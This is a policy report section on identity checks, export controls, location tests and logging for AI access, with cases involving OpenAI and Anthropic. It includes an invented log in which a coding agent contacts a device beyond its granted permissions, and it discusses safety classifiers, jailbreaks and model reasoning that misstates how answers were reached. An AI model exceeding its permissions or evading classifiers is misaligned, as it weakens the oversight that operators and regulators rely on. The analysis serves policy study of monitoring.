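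### Rules for ordinary users

China requires identity checks for nearly everyone. Under its deep synthesis rules, a service has to verify users by mobile number, identity card number, company registration code or the state's online identity system. A mobile number is the easiest option because Chinese phone companies must check an identity card before they connect a number, and since December 2019 they have also scanned the customer's face. The AI company can therefore text the user a code and rely on the phone company's identity check. It may never learn the user's name, but the police can get it with one further request to the phone company.

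Identifying users by phone number, as China does, takes the AI company little work because the state had already linked numbers to people. The United States has no such system, and Americans can buy a prepaid phone card without showing ID. The Chinese method also fails when someone borrows or buys a registered number, because the company will mistake that person for the registered owner.

US lawmakers have concentrated on children. The GUARD Act, a bill before Congress, would ban minors from "AI companions", chatbots that simulate a lasting personal or emotional relationship or that pose as a character or a sentient being. Users would need an account, and companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their holders proved they were adults. They could do so with an ID or with age information from a bank, an operating system or an app store, but not by just typing a date of birth. Companies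 would have to repeat the check periodically, and they could face a penalty of up to $250,000 for each violation.

The version of the bill that a congressional committee advanced in May 2026 requires age checks only for companion chatbots, and requires other chatbots to disclose that they are not human. An earlier version required age checks for all chatbots, and some press accounts still describe the bill that way. The bill does not appear to have become law. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee has since advanced four other proposals on chatbots and addictive design, which put the committee at odds with a package the House had already passed.

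The digital rights group EFF welcomes the narrower scope but still opposes the bill. It points out that millions of Americans have no current government ID or no account at a major bank. It also fears that a customer service bot that responds kindly to an angry caller might count as a companion. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the technology think tank ITIF, calls age verification an ineffective idea carried over from social media and favors parental controls and targeted safeguards instead.

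Age is probably the easiest fact for a state to justify checking, because a company can learn a user's age and keep no other information. The GUARD Act limits collection to the minimum necessary and forbids companies to sell or share the data. But it lets them keep the data for as long as they need it to "maintain compliance", and a company facing a fine of $250,000 has a reason to keep it as proof that it checked.

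### What OpenAI and Anthropic check

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025 as a condition for using some of its advanced models through the API. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), the process at first consisted mainly of checking a government ID. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes separate checks for businesses and individuals, and some products require both. The business review may include checking official company registers and tax records, and screening for legal and other risks.

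Avivah Litan, an industry analyst, told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI verifies the organisation and not each user. Checking a founder's passport therefore doesn't identify the other people who use the model through the organisation, such as a pharmacist.

A rejected customer has little recourse. OpenAI's staff cannot manually override a result, and the company does not explain individual decisions, though applicants keep any access they already had. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an independent developer describes completing the document and selfie steps, seeing a success message, and then finding the application rejected with no way to try again. One complaint doesn't show how common such errors are. Without an explanation, honest applicants can't learn what to correct, although giving reasons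 may also help fraudsters pass.

OpenAI asks for much more in its cybersecurity programme, which it launched in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls Daybreak. The programme loosens restrictions for people who defend computer systems, because a model that refuses every question about attacks is of little use to them. By April the company was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

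OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, a verified identity and a hardware key. To use GPT-6 Cyber, one of the most permissive models, an organisation needs Red status and separate approval for the model, and must send its requests from an approved IP address. OpenAI still blocks some requests from approved users, so it does not treat a verified identity as proof of good intentions.

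OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It apologised and invited their owners to apply again, but did not promise to readmit them. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, regardless of who applies. OpenAI warned in April that customers who get access through another company's platform may face limits, because OpenAI has less information about who they are and what they are doing.

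Anthropic may ask users for identification when they want certain capabilities, during routine account checks, or to meet legal duties. Another company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic does not copy the images but can open them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. As the data controller, Anthropic also decides how long Persona keeps them. A government can therefore demand the images from either company.

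Anthropic updated its privacy policy in June 2026, effective 8 July, to cover ID checks. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) presents the change as the latest event in a turbulent year and then turns immediately to the suspension of Anthropic's models, which encourages readers to connect the two. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), however, Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the checks are for a small group of users whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned, and give them a way to appeal.

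The company's explanation fits the checks better. Checking a small number of flagged accounts would not have helped on 12 June, when Anthropic needed to know the status of every user, and a check that accepts a driving licence often doesn't establish nationality. But the timing suggests a link to the Commerce Department's controls, and the new policy also allows Anthropic to collect information about citizenship. The company's explanation may be accurate for its current checks, but the policy's wording about "legal obligations" is broad enough to cover a nationality check if the department brings back its controls.

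### Do checks keep the wrong people out?

Banks have the longest record of checking who their customers are. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide complying with financial crime rules in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools, and it covers much more than identity checks.

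The results look poor beside the cost. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money in the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Europol estimated in 2016 that EU countries finally confiscate about 1.1% of criminal profits. These figures don't account for criminals who gave up, moved smaller sums or paid more to launder them, and nobody has a good estimate of how many did. The total amount of criminal money is also a guess, but criminals clearly still use banks after half a century of such rules.

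US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Customers avoided being reported by splitting their cash into amounts below the $10,000 that triggered a report.

Anti-laundering rules also harmed honest bank customers. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the account of Dahabshiil, the largest money transfer company serving Somalia, as it withdrew from businesses it considered a laundering risk. Somali families depended on the money that relatives sent through Dahabshiil. A bank that faces a large fine for one bad customer and earns little from a whole group of customers has good reason to drop the group. An AI company would face the same choice about users from a poor country whose documents Persona cannot read reliably.

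In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities by distillation. By Anthropic's count, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with the model, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Anthropic said one reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' ordinary ones.

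Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so its controls at the time had clearly failed. But nothing suggests that it had asked the holders of all these accounts for a passport and a live selfie. The figures show how little an ordinary sign-up form achieves, but we can't tell from them how well a full check would have worked.

If people would lend their passport and face for $50 each, 24,000 accounts would cost about $1.2 million. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training a model could afford that, but it would also have to recruit 24,000 people without any of them revealing the scheme, and replace them whenever Anthropic closed accounts. Identity checks should therefore work best against misuse that requires many accounts. Someone who wants a few good answers about a pathogen needs only one account, and may be able to open it under their own name.

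People who fail an identity check, or don't want to take one, can buy access from someone who passed. The AI company then has the seller's name on file for prompts the buyer wrote, which may be worse than having no name if investigators trust the record. Hardware keys don't prevent this, because the account holder is cooperating with the buyer. Limits on volume and simultaneous logins help somewhat, but a reseller with many small customers can look a lot like a successful app maker.

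Thieves can also use an account without its owner's knowledge. Programs connect to a model with an API key, a long password that the app maker's server sends with each request. Developers regularly leave these keys by mistake in code they publish, and anyone who finds one can use it at the developer's expense. A hardware key protects the founder when he logs in, but it does not protect an API key that his server sends thousands of times a day. The list of approved IP addresses that OpenAI requires for GPT-6 Cyber stops a stolen key from working on the thief's own machine.

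The largest gap is open-weight models, which people can use without an account. When OpenAI launched its cyber programme, it expected that models with strong cyber abilities, some of them open-weight, would soon be widely available. If so, an identity check on a closed model can delay a determined attacker only until a good enough model is free to download. The authorities may also lose information, because an attacker who switches to running a model on a rented computer leaves a billing record for chip-hours instead of a log of use that might have triggered a safety classifier. Some honest users will switch too, including people without identity documents and researchers who don't want to send Persona a photo of their face.

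Defenders of identity checks can accept most of this, because a check can be useful without stopping everyone. It makes each account harder to get, and many people who would misuse a free account will not commit document fraud to get another. False identities also provide evidence. If forty accounts share a face, phone or payment card, the company can close them all at once, and prosecutors can prove the offence of using a forged passport without having to interpret any prompts. Banks' records are valuable to investigators for similar reasons, and the share of money seized does not measure that value.

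This reply is convincing when the company would otherwise refuse everyone. OpenAI would be unlikely to offer GPT-6 Cyber to anonymous users, so verification gives thousands of defenders access to it, and they can decide whether that is worth a passport scan. The reply is much weaker for general chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people already have access and a check can only take it away. The company would also have to protect the identity documents it collects. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that a breach at an outside contractor may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age.

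## Which country's law applies to a query?

Unlike machine parts, which customs officers can stop at a border, a query can pass through several countries in a second. Each country may have a reason to regulate the query, so the user's nationality does not settle which country's rules apply.

Suppose a Canadian engineer lives in Seattle on a temporary work visa. Her employer, a US software firm, buys access to a US company's model and has chosen to send its requests to a data centre in Frankfurt because most of its customers are European. She asks the model to look for security flaws in the code that controls a water pump and emails the answer to a colleague in Toronto.

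### One query, seven tests

Lawmakers can attach a rule to at least seven facts about this query.

| Test | Result for the engineer's query | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality of the user | Canada | Her employer |
| Physical location of the user | United States | Her employer; the AI company can estimate it |
| Legal residence of the user | United States, but only temporarily | Her employer |
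| Ownership of the customer | United States | Her employer |
| Place of the data centre | Germany | The AI company or its cloud provider |
| Seat of the AI company | United States | Everyone |
| Destination of the answer | Canada | The engineer and her colleague |

The June order combined nationality with residence. It would have barred the engineer but not the American at the next desk, and a green card would have made her eligible again even if she kept the same home and job. Such rules assume that people take what they learn back to their home countries. That makes sense for someone who has studied jet engine design, but an AI company can end the engineer's access to its model by closing her account on the day she leaves.

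A physical location test suits rules that protect the public in a particular place. But it treats visitors as locals, so the engineer could lose access during a week's holiday in a country that the AI company does not serve. An ownership test depends on who controls her employer, regardless of where she is. If a group in Shenzhen bought 60% of the firm, the result would change immediately for every employee, whatever their nationality.

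Germany's claim is the least obvious. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies when a company processes personal data as part of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the person concerned lives. If a German subsidiary runs the Frankfurt data centre, it has at least some duties under the GDPR towards a Canadian in Seattle.

In practice, the country where an AI company is based has the most power over it. Lutnick could enforce his order because Anthropic's managers and bank accounts are in the United States. Canada could have done little to keep the model available, even when a Canadian citizen sends the query and the answer is received in Canada.

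An AI company rarely learns where a customer sends an answer, but the destination can affect which laws apply. If an answer contained technical information controlled by US export law, an engineer in the United States who sent it to a colleague in Canada would be exporting it, although most controlled items can go to Canada without a licence. If the colleague were in Paris, the EU's AI Act might apply to the engineer's employer, because the Act covers some foreign businesses when people in the EU use the output of their systems.

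### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department assumed in June that letting a foreigner query a model is an export, although no court appears to have ruled on the question.

The department's letter gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. Lutnick cited this risk in the letter, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

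Both grounds cover only the export, re-export or transfer of an item. Before the department can argue about danger, it has to show that the model is such an item and that the engineer's query transfers it to her.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible". He distinguished three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its answers and any access to the model.

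The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, fit export law best, because anyone who has them can run a copy. But API users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might have fixed the problem. The engineer's case is more complicated. If the model runs in Frankfurt, a copy of the weights has already been sent to Germany. That is much closer to an ordinary export, but the AI company or its cloud provider made it before she asked anything.

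The regulations apply less obviously to a model's answers. They define "technology" as information needed to develop or use the items they cover, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this definition arguably covers some of what a model writes. If the engineer received a working attack on the pump, the department could say that technology had passed to a Canadian. It could hardly say this about an answer unrelated to the covered items, such as a recipe.

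Rozenshtein found it "far from clear" that remote use counts as an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use US software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

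The essay on Harvard Law Review's blog focuses on the word "release" in the deemed-export rule, section 734.13 of the regulations, which applies only when a company releases technology or source code. The engineer's query would count as an export to Canada only if the answer released the model's technology to her. In 2016 the department explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to it. The engineer sees only the model's answer, not its weights, architecture or source code.

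According to the essay, the department would probably reply that users can copy a model by distillation, so access amounts to release. In response, the essay compares models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but expressly excludes object code, the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct source code from it. If the possibility of that laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make providing a model's answer a release.

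This argument is convincing for the engineer but less so for her colleague if he queries the model from Toronto, because object code is excluded only from the rule on deemed exports, and sending it to another country is still an export. He would have to rely on three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that using software remotely, without receiving technology or source code, is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions remain on the bureau's website. But BIS could change its position, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A challenger such as Legion has to show that Lutnick clearly exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution.

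Another weakness of the distillation argument is that the copying Anthropic reported in February took millions of exchanges. The risk of such copying is a better reason to limit the number of exchanges than to ban one question.

Rozenshtein's theory about answers is the best one for reaching ordinary users, but Lutnick did not use it. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter, which named two models but no category of answers. Mayer Brown adds that the letter does not identify which controlled items the models are needed to develop, produce or use. To ban every answer because a few might be dangerous, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop those few, which was in dispute.

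### The two grounds and the exception for published software

Even if a query is an export, the military-intelligence ground supports only part of the order. Lutnick could argue that the models might reach Chinese intelligence through a third country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' cyberattack abilities give this fear a factual basis, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person. Earlier "is informed" letters on chips restricted dealings with specific counterparties, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

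Evidence of a leak would strengthen this ground. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The report had a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

Section 4817 fits the technology better but raises a procedural problem. It lists informing a company that it needs a licence as an example of an interim control, which helps Lutnick's case. But the controls are meant for technologies that the government has first identified through a process involving several departments and the public. In its June letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo asked whether the department had followed the required steps. S&P Global reports that Kessler, the head of BIS, has since confirmed that no interagency review took place. A letter under section 744.22 may not need such a review,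 but section 4817 is hard to rely on without one.

Anthropic could also have cited section 734.7, which exempts published software from the regulations. The blog essay calls this "a plausible out", since Fable 5 had been on general release. But this argument is hard to combine with Anthropic's best defence, which is that users receive no software at all. Mythos 5 was not public, since only a small number of partners could use it. The exemption fits open-weight models much better because anyone can download them, so a company that releases its weights publicly can escape controls that might apply to one that doesn't.

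According to the blog essay, other laws would not have served Lutnick any better. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but sanctions law contains the exemption for informational materials that Legion invokes, and it has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish the technical features that concern it in a temporary category of its control list, so that all developers could see what the controls cover.

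The department therefore plausibly has authority over the weights, copies of a model in foreign data centres and perhaps some dangerous answers. The blanket ban on foreign users went further than the current regulations support. Lutnick has not conceded this. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that a licence was "no longer required" for exports of the models, including deemed exports, which implies that the law had required one until then.

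### Renting chips to Chinese companies

A rule that took effect on 19 November lets the department control remote use without classifying it as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to some data centres, wherever in the world they are. The requirement applies if the sender knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

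According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units. About 760 of these chips reach the threshold. Operators have to add up data centres that share their work over a network, so they can't stay under the threshold by splitting a large customer among several buildings.

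The controlled item is a physically shipped chip, and the remote customer matters only as its eventual user. This avoids the argument about "release". The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud services but not entirely abandoned it.

The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Dubai takes on a large Chinese customer two years after buying its chips, its operator will need a licence then. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

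Nothing changes for the engineer, since her employer is American. Even if her employer belonged to a Chinese group, her queries would use a tiny fraction of 760 chips. The rule is much better targeted than the June order, and it gives companies a number to plan around and a chance to comment. But it depends on corporate records that can be hard to check, and it will miss a Chinese developer that rents 500 chips from each of several unconnected suppliers.

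The November rule also removed the category for model weights from the control list. The Biden administration had created that category for some advanced closed models in January 2025, through *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but the Trump administration never enforced it. The list now has entries for the chips that run a model like Mythos, but no entry written for the model itself.

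BIS sometimes uses a test other than headquarters. Its January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 chips uses location, requiring exporters to list intended remote users who are in countries such as Belarus, China and Cuba (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). Another rule would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

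### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025, Anthropic adopted its own ownership test. It now refuses any customer that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever that customer operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies had been accessing its models through subsidiaries in other countries.

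Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a parent company to share data or help the intelligence services, and that a subsidiary in Singapore can't easily refuse its parent. It also mentioned distillation. The argument about legal pressure supports testing ownership instead of nationality, because a Singaporean working at that subsidiary answers to a Chinese parent company and a Chinese citizen working at a US bank doesn't. An executive put the revenue lost through the decision in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

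"Indirectly" can be read in at least two ways. Suppose a Chinese group owns 60% of a Dutch holding company, which owns 60% of a German software firm. If Anthropic multiplies the shares, the group owns 36% of the German firm, and the firm passes. If Anthropic asks who controls each company in the chain, the group controls the German firm through the Dutch company, and the firm fails. The second reading fits better because Anthropic's stated concern is control. Neither reading covers an investor with 30% of the shares and a veto over important decisions, unless Anthropic considers more than the percentage.

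Anthropic's updated policy on access to Claude took effect on 12 November 2026. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reports that the policy bars organisations under majority Russian control from using Claude, regardless of their employees' location or citizenship, and that it also covers access through cloud companies and resellers. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. Kommersant connects it with Anthropic's planned stock market listing and a wish to remove revenue from customers who break the regional rules.

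Location still matters for individuals. A connection from an unsupported region can trigger an identity check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). The results seem uneven. Some users said they kept their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, while one said Anthropic approved him and then closed his account after a second check on 12 November. These reports come from the users themselves, and Anthropic had published no totals. But they suggest that people who fail a location test may believe they failed a nationality test, especially if nobody explains the decision.

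### Working out where a user is

Companies usually start with the IP address. Commercial databases match blocks of addresses to places, using registration records and network measurements. They are usually right about the country but much less reliable about the city. They locate the point where the traffic joins the public internet, which may not be where the user is. If the engineer connects through her employer's network while on holiday in Shanghai, she appears to be in Seattle. A roaming phone also often sends its traffic through its home network, so travellers can appear to be at home even when they aren't trying to hide their location.

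People can hide their location with a VPN, which replaces their IP address with that of a server in another country. AI companies can block addresses that belong to known VPN providers, but some services route traffic through ordinary home connections, which are much harder to recognise.

Billing gives a second clue, because the first digits of a card number identify the bank that issued it, and so usually the country. But the engineer may still be using her Canadian card, and a reseller's card shows only where the reseller banks. Account history adds earlier IP addresses, the country code of a phone number, the computer's time zone and the hours when someone is active. If an account has logins from Seattle and Singapore an hour apart, two people are sharing it or somebody is using a VPN.

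A company can also estimate how far away a device is by measuring how quickly it responds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a device that responds within 10 milliseconds, round trip, is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow response doesn't show that the device is farther away, since a bad connection can also cause delay. Somebody in Shanghai who remotely controls a computer in Seattle will appear to be in Seattle.

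Combining these clues helps, but even a good test makes many mistakes when few users are in unsupported regions. Suppose 1,000 of a company's million users are in such regions, and its checks flag 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. The company would flag 900 people correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about one flagged user in twelve would be in an unsupported region. It makes sense to ask flagged users for more evidence before closing their accounts. None of the clues shows nationality, which the June order depended on.

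Intermediaries hide most of these clues, because the AI company sees the intermediary's servers and invoice address instead of the user's. Greenberg Traurig warns that a company's duties may extend to requests that its internal tools and agents send for foreign staff. Because some tools automatically switch to the newest model, an employer could give foreign staff a controlled model without anyone deciding to do so. A vendor might also keep sending requests to that model after the employer believes the requests have stopped.

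AI companies use contracts to control where their models are used. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers and their users to follow its policy on supported regions. This gives Anthropic grounds to cut off a customer that breaks the terms, but it doesn't tell Anthropic who is using the model. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that Chinese companies were using overseas entities and cloud services to reach Claude ten months after the ownership rule began. An intermediary could pass on the user's country with each request, but the AI company would still have to trust the intermediary, which earns money from the traffic.

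### Conflicting orders

The engineer's query may leave a log in Frankfurt. In 2018 the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act after Microsoft refused to give US investigators emails stored in Ireland. Under the Act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid order, wherever it keeps the data. Prosecutors could therefore order the US company to retrieve the engineer's prompts from Germany. If a cloud company holds the log and the AI company can't open it, as on Amazon's Bedrock, prosecutors would have to get the log from the cloud company.

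Under Article 48 of the GDPR, which was written for orders like this, EU countries may recognise or enforce a foreign court's or authority's demand for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A company that sends the log without a proper basis in European law risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but a US judge can hold the company in contempt if it refuses to send it.

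The conflict does not always arise, because Article 48 leaves the GDPR's other grounds for transferring data in place. European regulators accept that a company may sometimes use one, though they interpret the exceptions narrowly. Prosecutors can also ask German authorities for the log under a treaty, but this is slower.

The CLOUD Act also lets a provider ask the judge to cancel an order, but only if the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and obeying would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. The engineer's case meets neither condition, because she lives in Seattle and Germany had no such agreement. By 2025, only the agreements with Britain and Australia were in force. A judge could still consider Germany's interests under older case law, but wouldn't be bound by them.

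Some states try to avoid the problem with data-localisation rules, which require companies to keep certain data in the country. Russia requires companies that collect its citizens' personal data to store it in Russia. China imposes a similar duty on operators of critical infrastructure, and forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store payment data only in India.

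Localisation gives local police a server they can reach, but it doesn't keep out foreign authorities if the company that controls the server has to obey them. The US CLOUD Act covers data that a provider controls, even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive in France told a Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French consent, though he said it had not happened. To keep US authorities out, the German state would need a data centre whose operator is beyond the reach of US courts and has a model it can run there.

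### How allied governments reacted

Allied politicians treated the June order as a warning. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who said that a country that depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off the model while British researchers were studying it and British hospitals were piloting it. Axios reported that losing the model had weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

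Bracy also mentions the European Commission's plan to strengthen Europe's chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software, and Canada's new AI strategy, which promises Canadians more choice of AI tools. Both came out before 12 June, so neither was a response to the order, but the order made both easier to justify.

Allies have some reason to doubt that location in Europe protects them. A hospital in Lyon could have insisted on a data centre and storage in Europe and a contract under French law, and it would still have lost Fable 5 that Friday, because access depended on where Anthropic is based. The contract might have entitled it to a refund. Baker McKenzie's Brian Hengesbaugh, whom Bracy quotes, advises companies to include the sudden loss of a model in their continuity plans, which in practice means testing a second model before they need it.

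A government that wants more than a backup would need the weights on machines that no US company controls. But US export law applies most clearly to the weights, so the US government could block the transfer. The remaining options are models from the allies' own companies and open-weight models. The open-weight models include Chinese ones that nearly 80 security experts, in a letter asking the White House to lift the order, described as only months behind the best American models.

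## What can a log show about the capabilities a user drew on?

A company that knows who sent a query and from which country still needs to look at the exchange to learn what the model did. The two log records below are invented. One is for the pharmacist in Lyon, whose reference app uses the model through an API. The other is for the engineer in Seattle, who has now told an agent to find and repair the flaws in her pump software.

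| Field | Pharmacist's chat | Engineer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Account | App maker in Dublin, user code 7F3A | US software firm, user code 20C9 |
| Time | Tuesday, 10.14.07 to 10.14.15 | Tuesday, 14.02 to 16.47 |
| Model version | Model A, build 12 | Model B, build 3 |
| Prompt | "How does this nerve agent act on the body?" | "Find the security flaws in the pump controller and test your fixes." |
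| Answer | Four paragraphs on nerves and antidotes | Report on three flaws, with repaired files |
| Classifier verdict | Chemical weapons, score 0.71: flagged, answer sent | 209 steps benign, 3 ambiguous |
| Tools called | None | Code runner 140 times, file editor 51, browser 21 |
| Permissions | None needed | Run code and change files in one project; read web pages |
| Outside systems touched | None | Code host, a supplier's website, a device at 10.0.4.17 |

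The pharmacist's record covers one question and one answer. An agent works in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software around it checks the permissions, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which writes its next request. The engineer's agent repeated this loop 212 times. A useful execution log records the request, the permission check and the result for every step, because her prompt and the final report leave out almost everything in between.

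A reviewer would probably start with the bottom two rows. The agent had permission to work in one project and to read web pages, but it also contacted a device. The log gives the device's address but doesn't show whether it is a spare pump on a workbench or one that supplies a town. Only the engineer's firm could confirm which.

The AI company may also be unable to see whether a command was carried out. Ansari notes that Anthropic defines the format of Claude's requests to run a command or edit a file but leaves customers to run these tools on their own machines, while OpenAI also offers an isolated environment of its own. When the customer runs the tool, the AI company can log the command and the result the customer's software sends back. The log would therefore record "done" even if the software sent that reply without running anything.

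Some logs also include the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic can return this reasoning to customers in full, while OpenAI returns only summaries. Research that Ansari cites found that this reasoning sometimes doesn't match how the model reached its answer, so investigators could be misled if they treat it as an accurate account.

The account field is less useful when an agent starts helper agents, some of them running on another company's model, because each company then logs only part of the job. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call tying every action to a responsible human "thin" identification, and compare it to banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks. They propose a new kind of corporation that identifiable people own and AI agents run. Its acts would have legal effect only if they carried the corporation's digital certificate. That could work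 for contracts and loans, where the other side can insist on seeing the certificate, but an agent can break into a website without showing one.

### Who decides which capability it was?

The table has no row for "capability used" because that is a judgement, unlike the time, which a system observes directly. Usually the judgement is made by a classifier, which reads a request or an answer and returns a score, such as the pharmacist's 0.71. The company chooses the score at which it flags or blocks the text.

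Companies make this judgement in different ways. In Ansari's comparison, Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, Google lets customers set blocking thresholds for four categories of harm, and OpenAI offers a free moderation service that an app maker has to call separately. Anthropic applies its own filters on its servers. One company could flag a prompt that another lets through, so a government that added up the flags from all four would learn little from the total.

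Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 allow benign requests and block harmful ones, such as a request to build a chain of software exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, which clearly concern cybersecurity but could serve defence, such as a search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic adds what it calls a safety margin, so the classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

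The safety margin, which blocks some harmless requests, exists because classifiers make mistakes and people learn to trick them. Most jailbreaks are narrow and move the boundary only a little, so with the margin in place they let through requests that were unlikely to hurt anyone. As of the end of June, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor in this way. The margin hinders honest users, especially programmers and people who defend networks.

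When the classifiers block a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. So the engineer could ask Fable 5 about her pump and get her answer from Opus 4.8. If the log named only Fable 5, a reader would overestimate the capabilities she drew on.

Anthropic blocks many requests that it believes to be harmless, so a block is weak evidence against the person who sent the request. An agency also can't compare one month's flags with the next unless it knows which classifier produced them. The classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned in July flags ordinary coding more often, so the number of flags could have risen even if users' behavior didn't change.

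Many large models use only some of their internal parts, known as experts, for each request, so a record of which experts were active may reveal something about a request without anyone reading it. Ansari describes how such a record could distinguish, for example, coding from recalling facts. None of the four providers gives these records to customers. Even if they did, the records would be unlikely to distinguish an attacker from a defender, since both are writing code.

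### The arithmetic of false alarms

Harmful requests are probably even rarer than users in unsupported regions, so false alarms are a bigger problem for classifiers than for location checks. Suppose a company receives 100 million requests, of which one in a million is harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

- Harmful requests: 100,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 100, of which the classifier catches 99.
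- Harmless requests: 99,999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 100,000 false alarms.

About one alarm in a thousand is true. Catching the one harmful request the classifier misses would add one true alarm, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 90,000 false ones. Even at that lower rate, about 99 in 100 alarms would still be false. For half the alarms to be true, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in a million.

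If the company had to report every flag, the government would receive about 100,000 harmless requests, including the pharmacist's, along with the 99 it wanted. If the company received all 100 million requests in one day and an official needed five minutes for each flag, the agency would need more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days to keep up.

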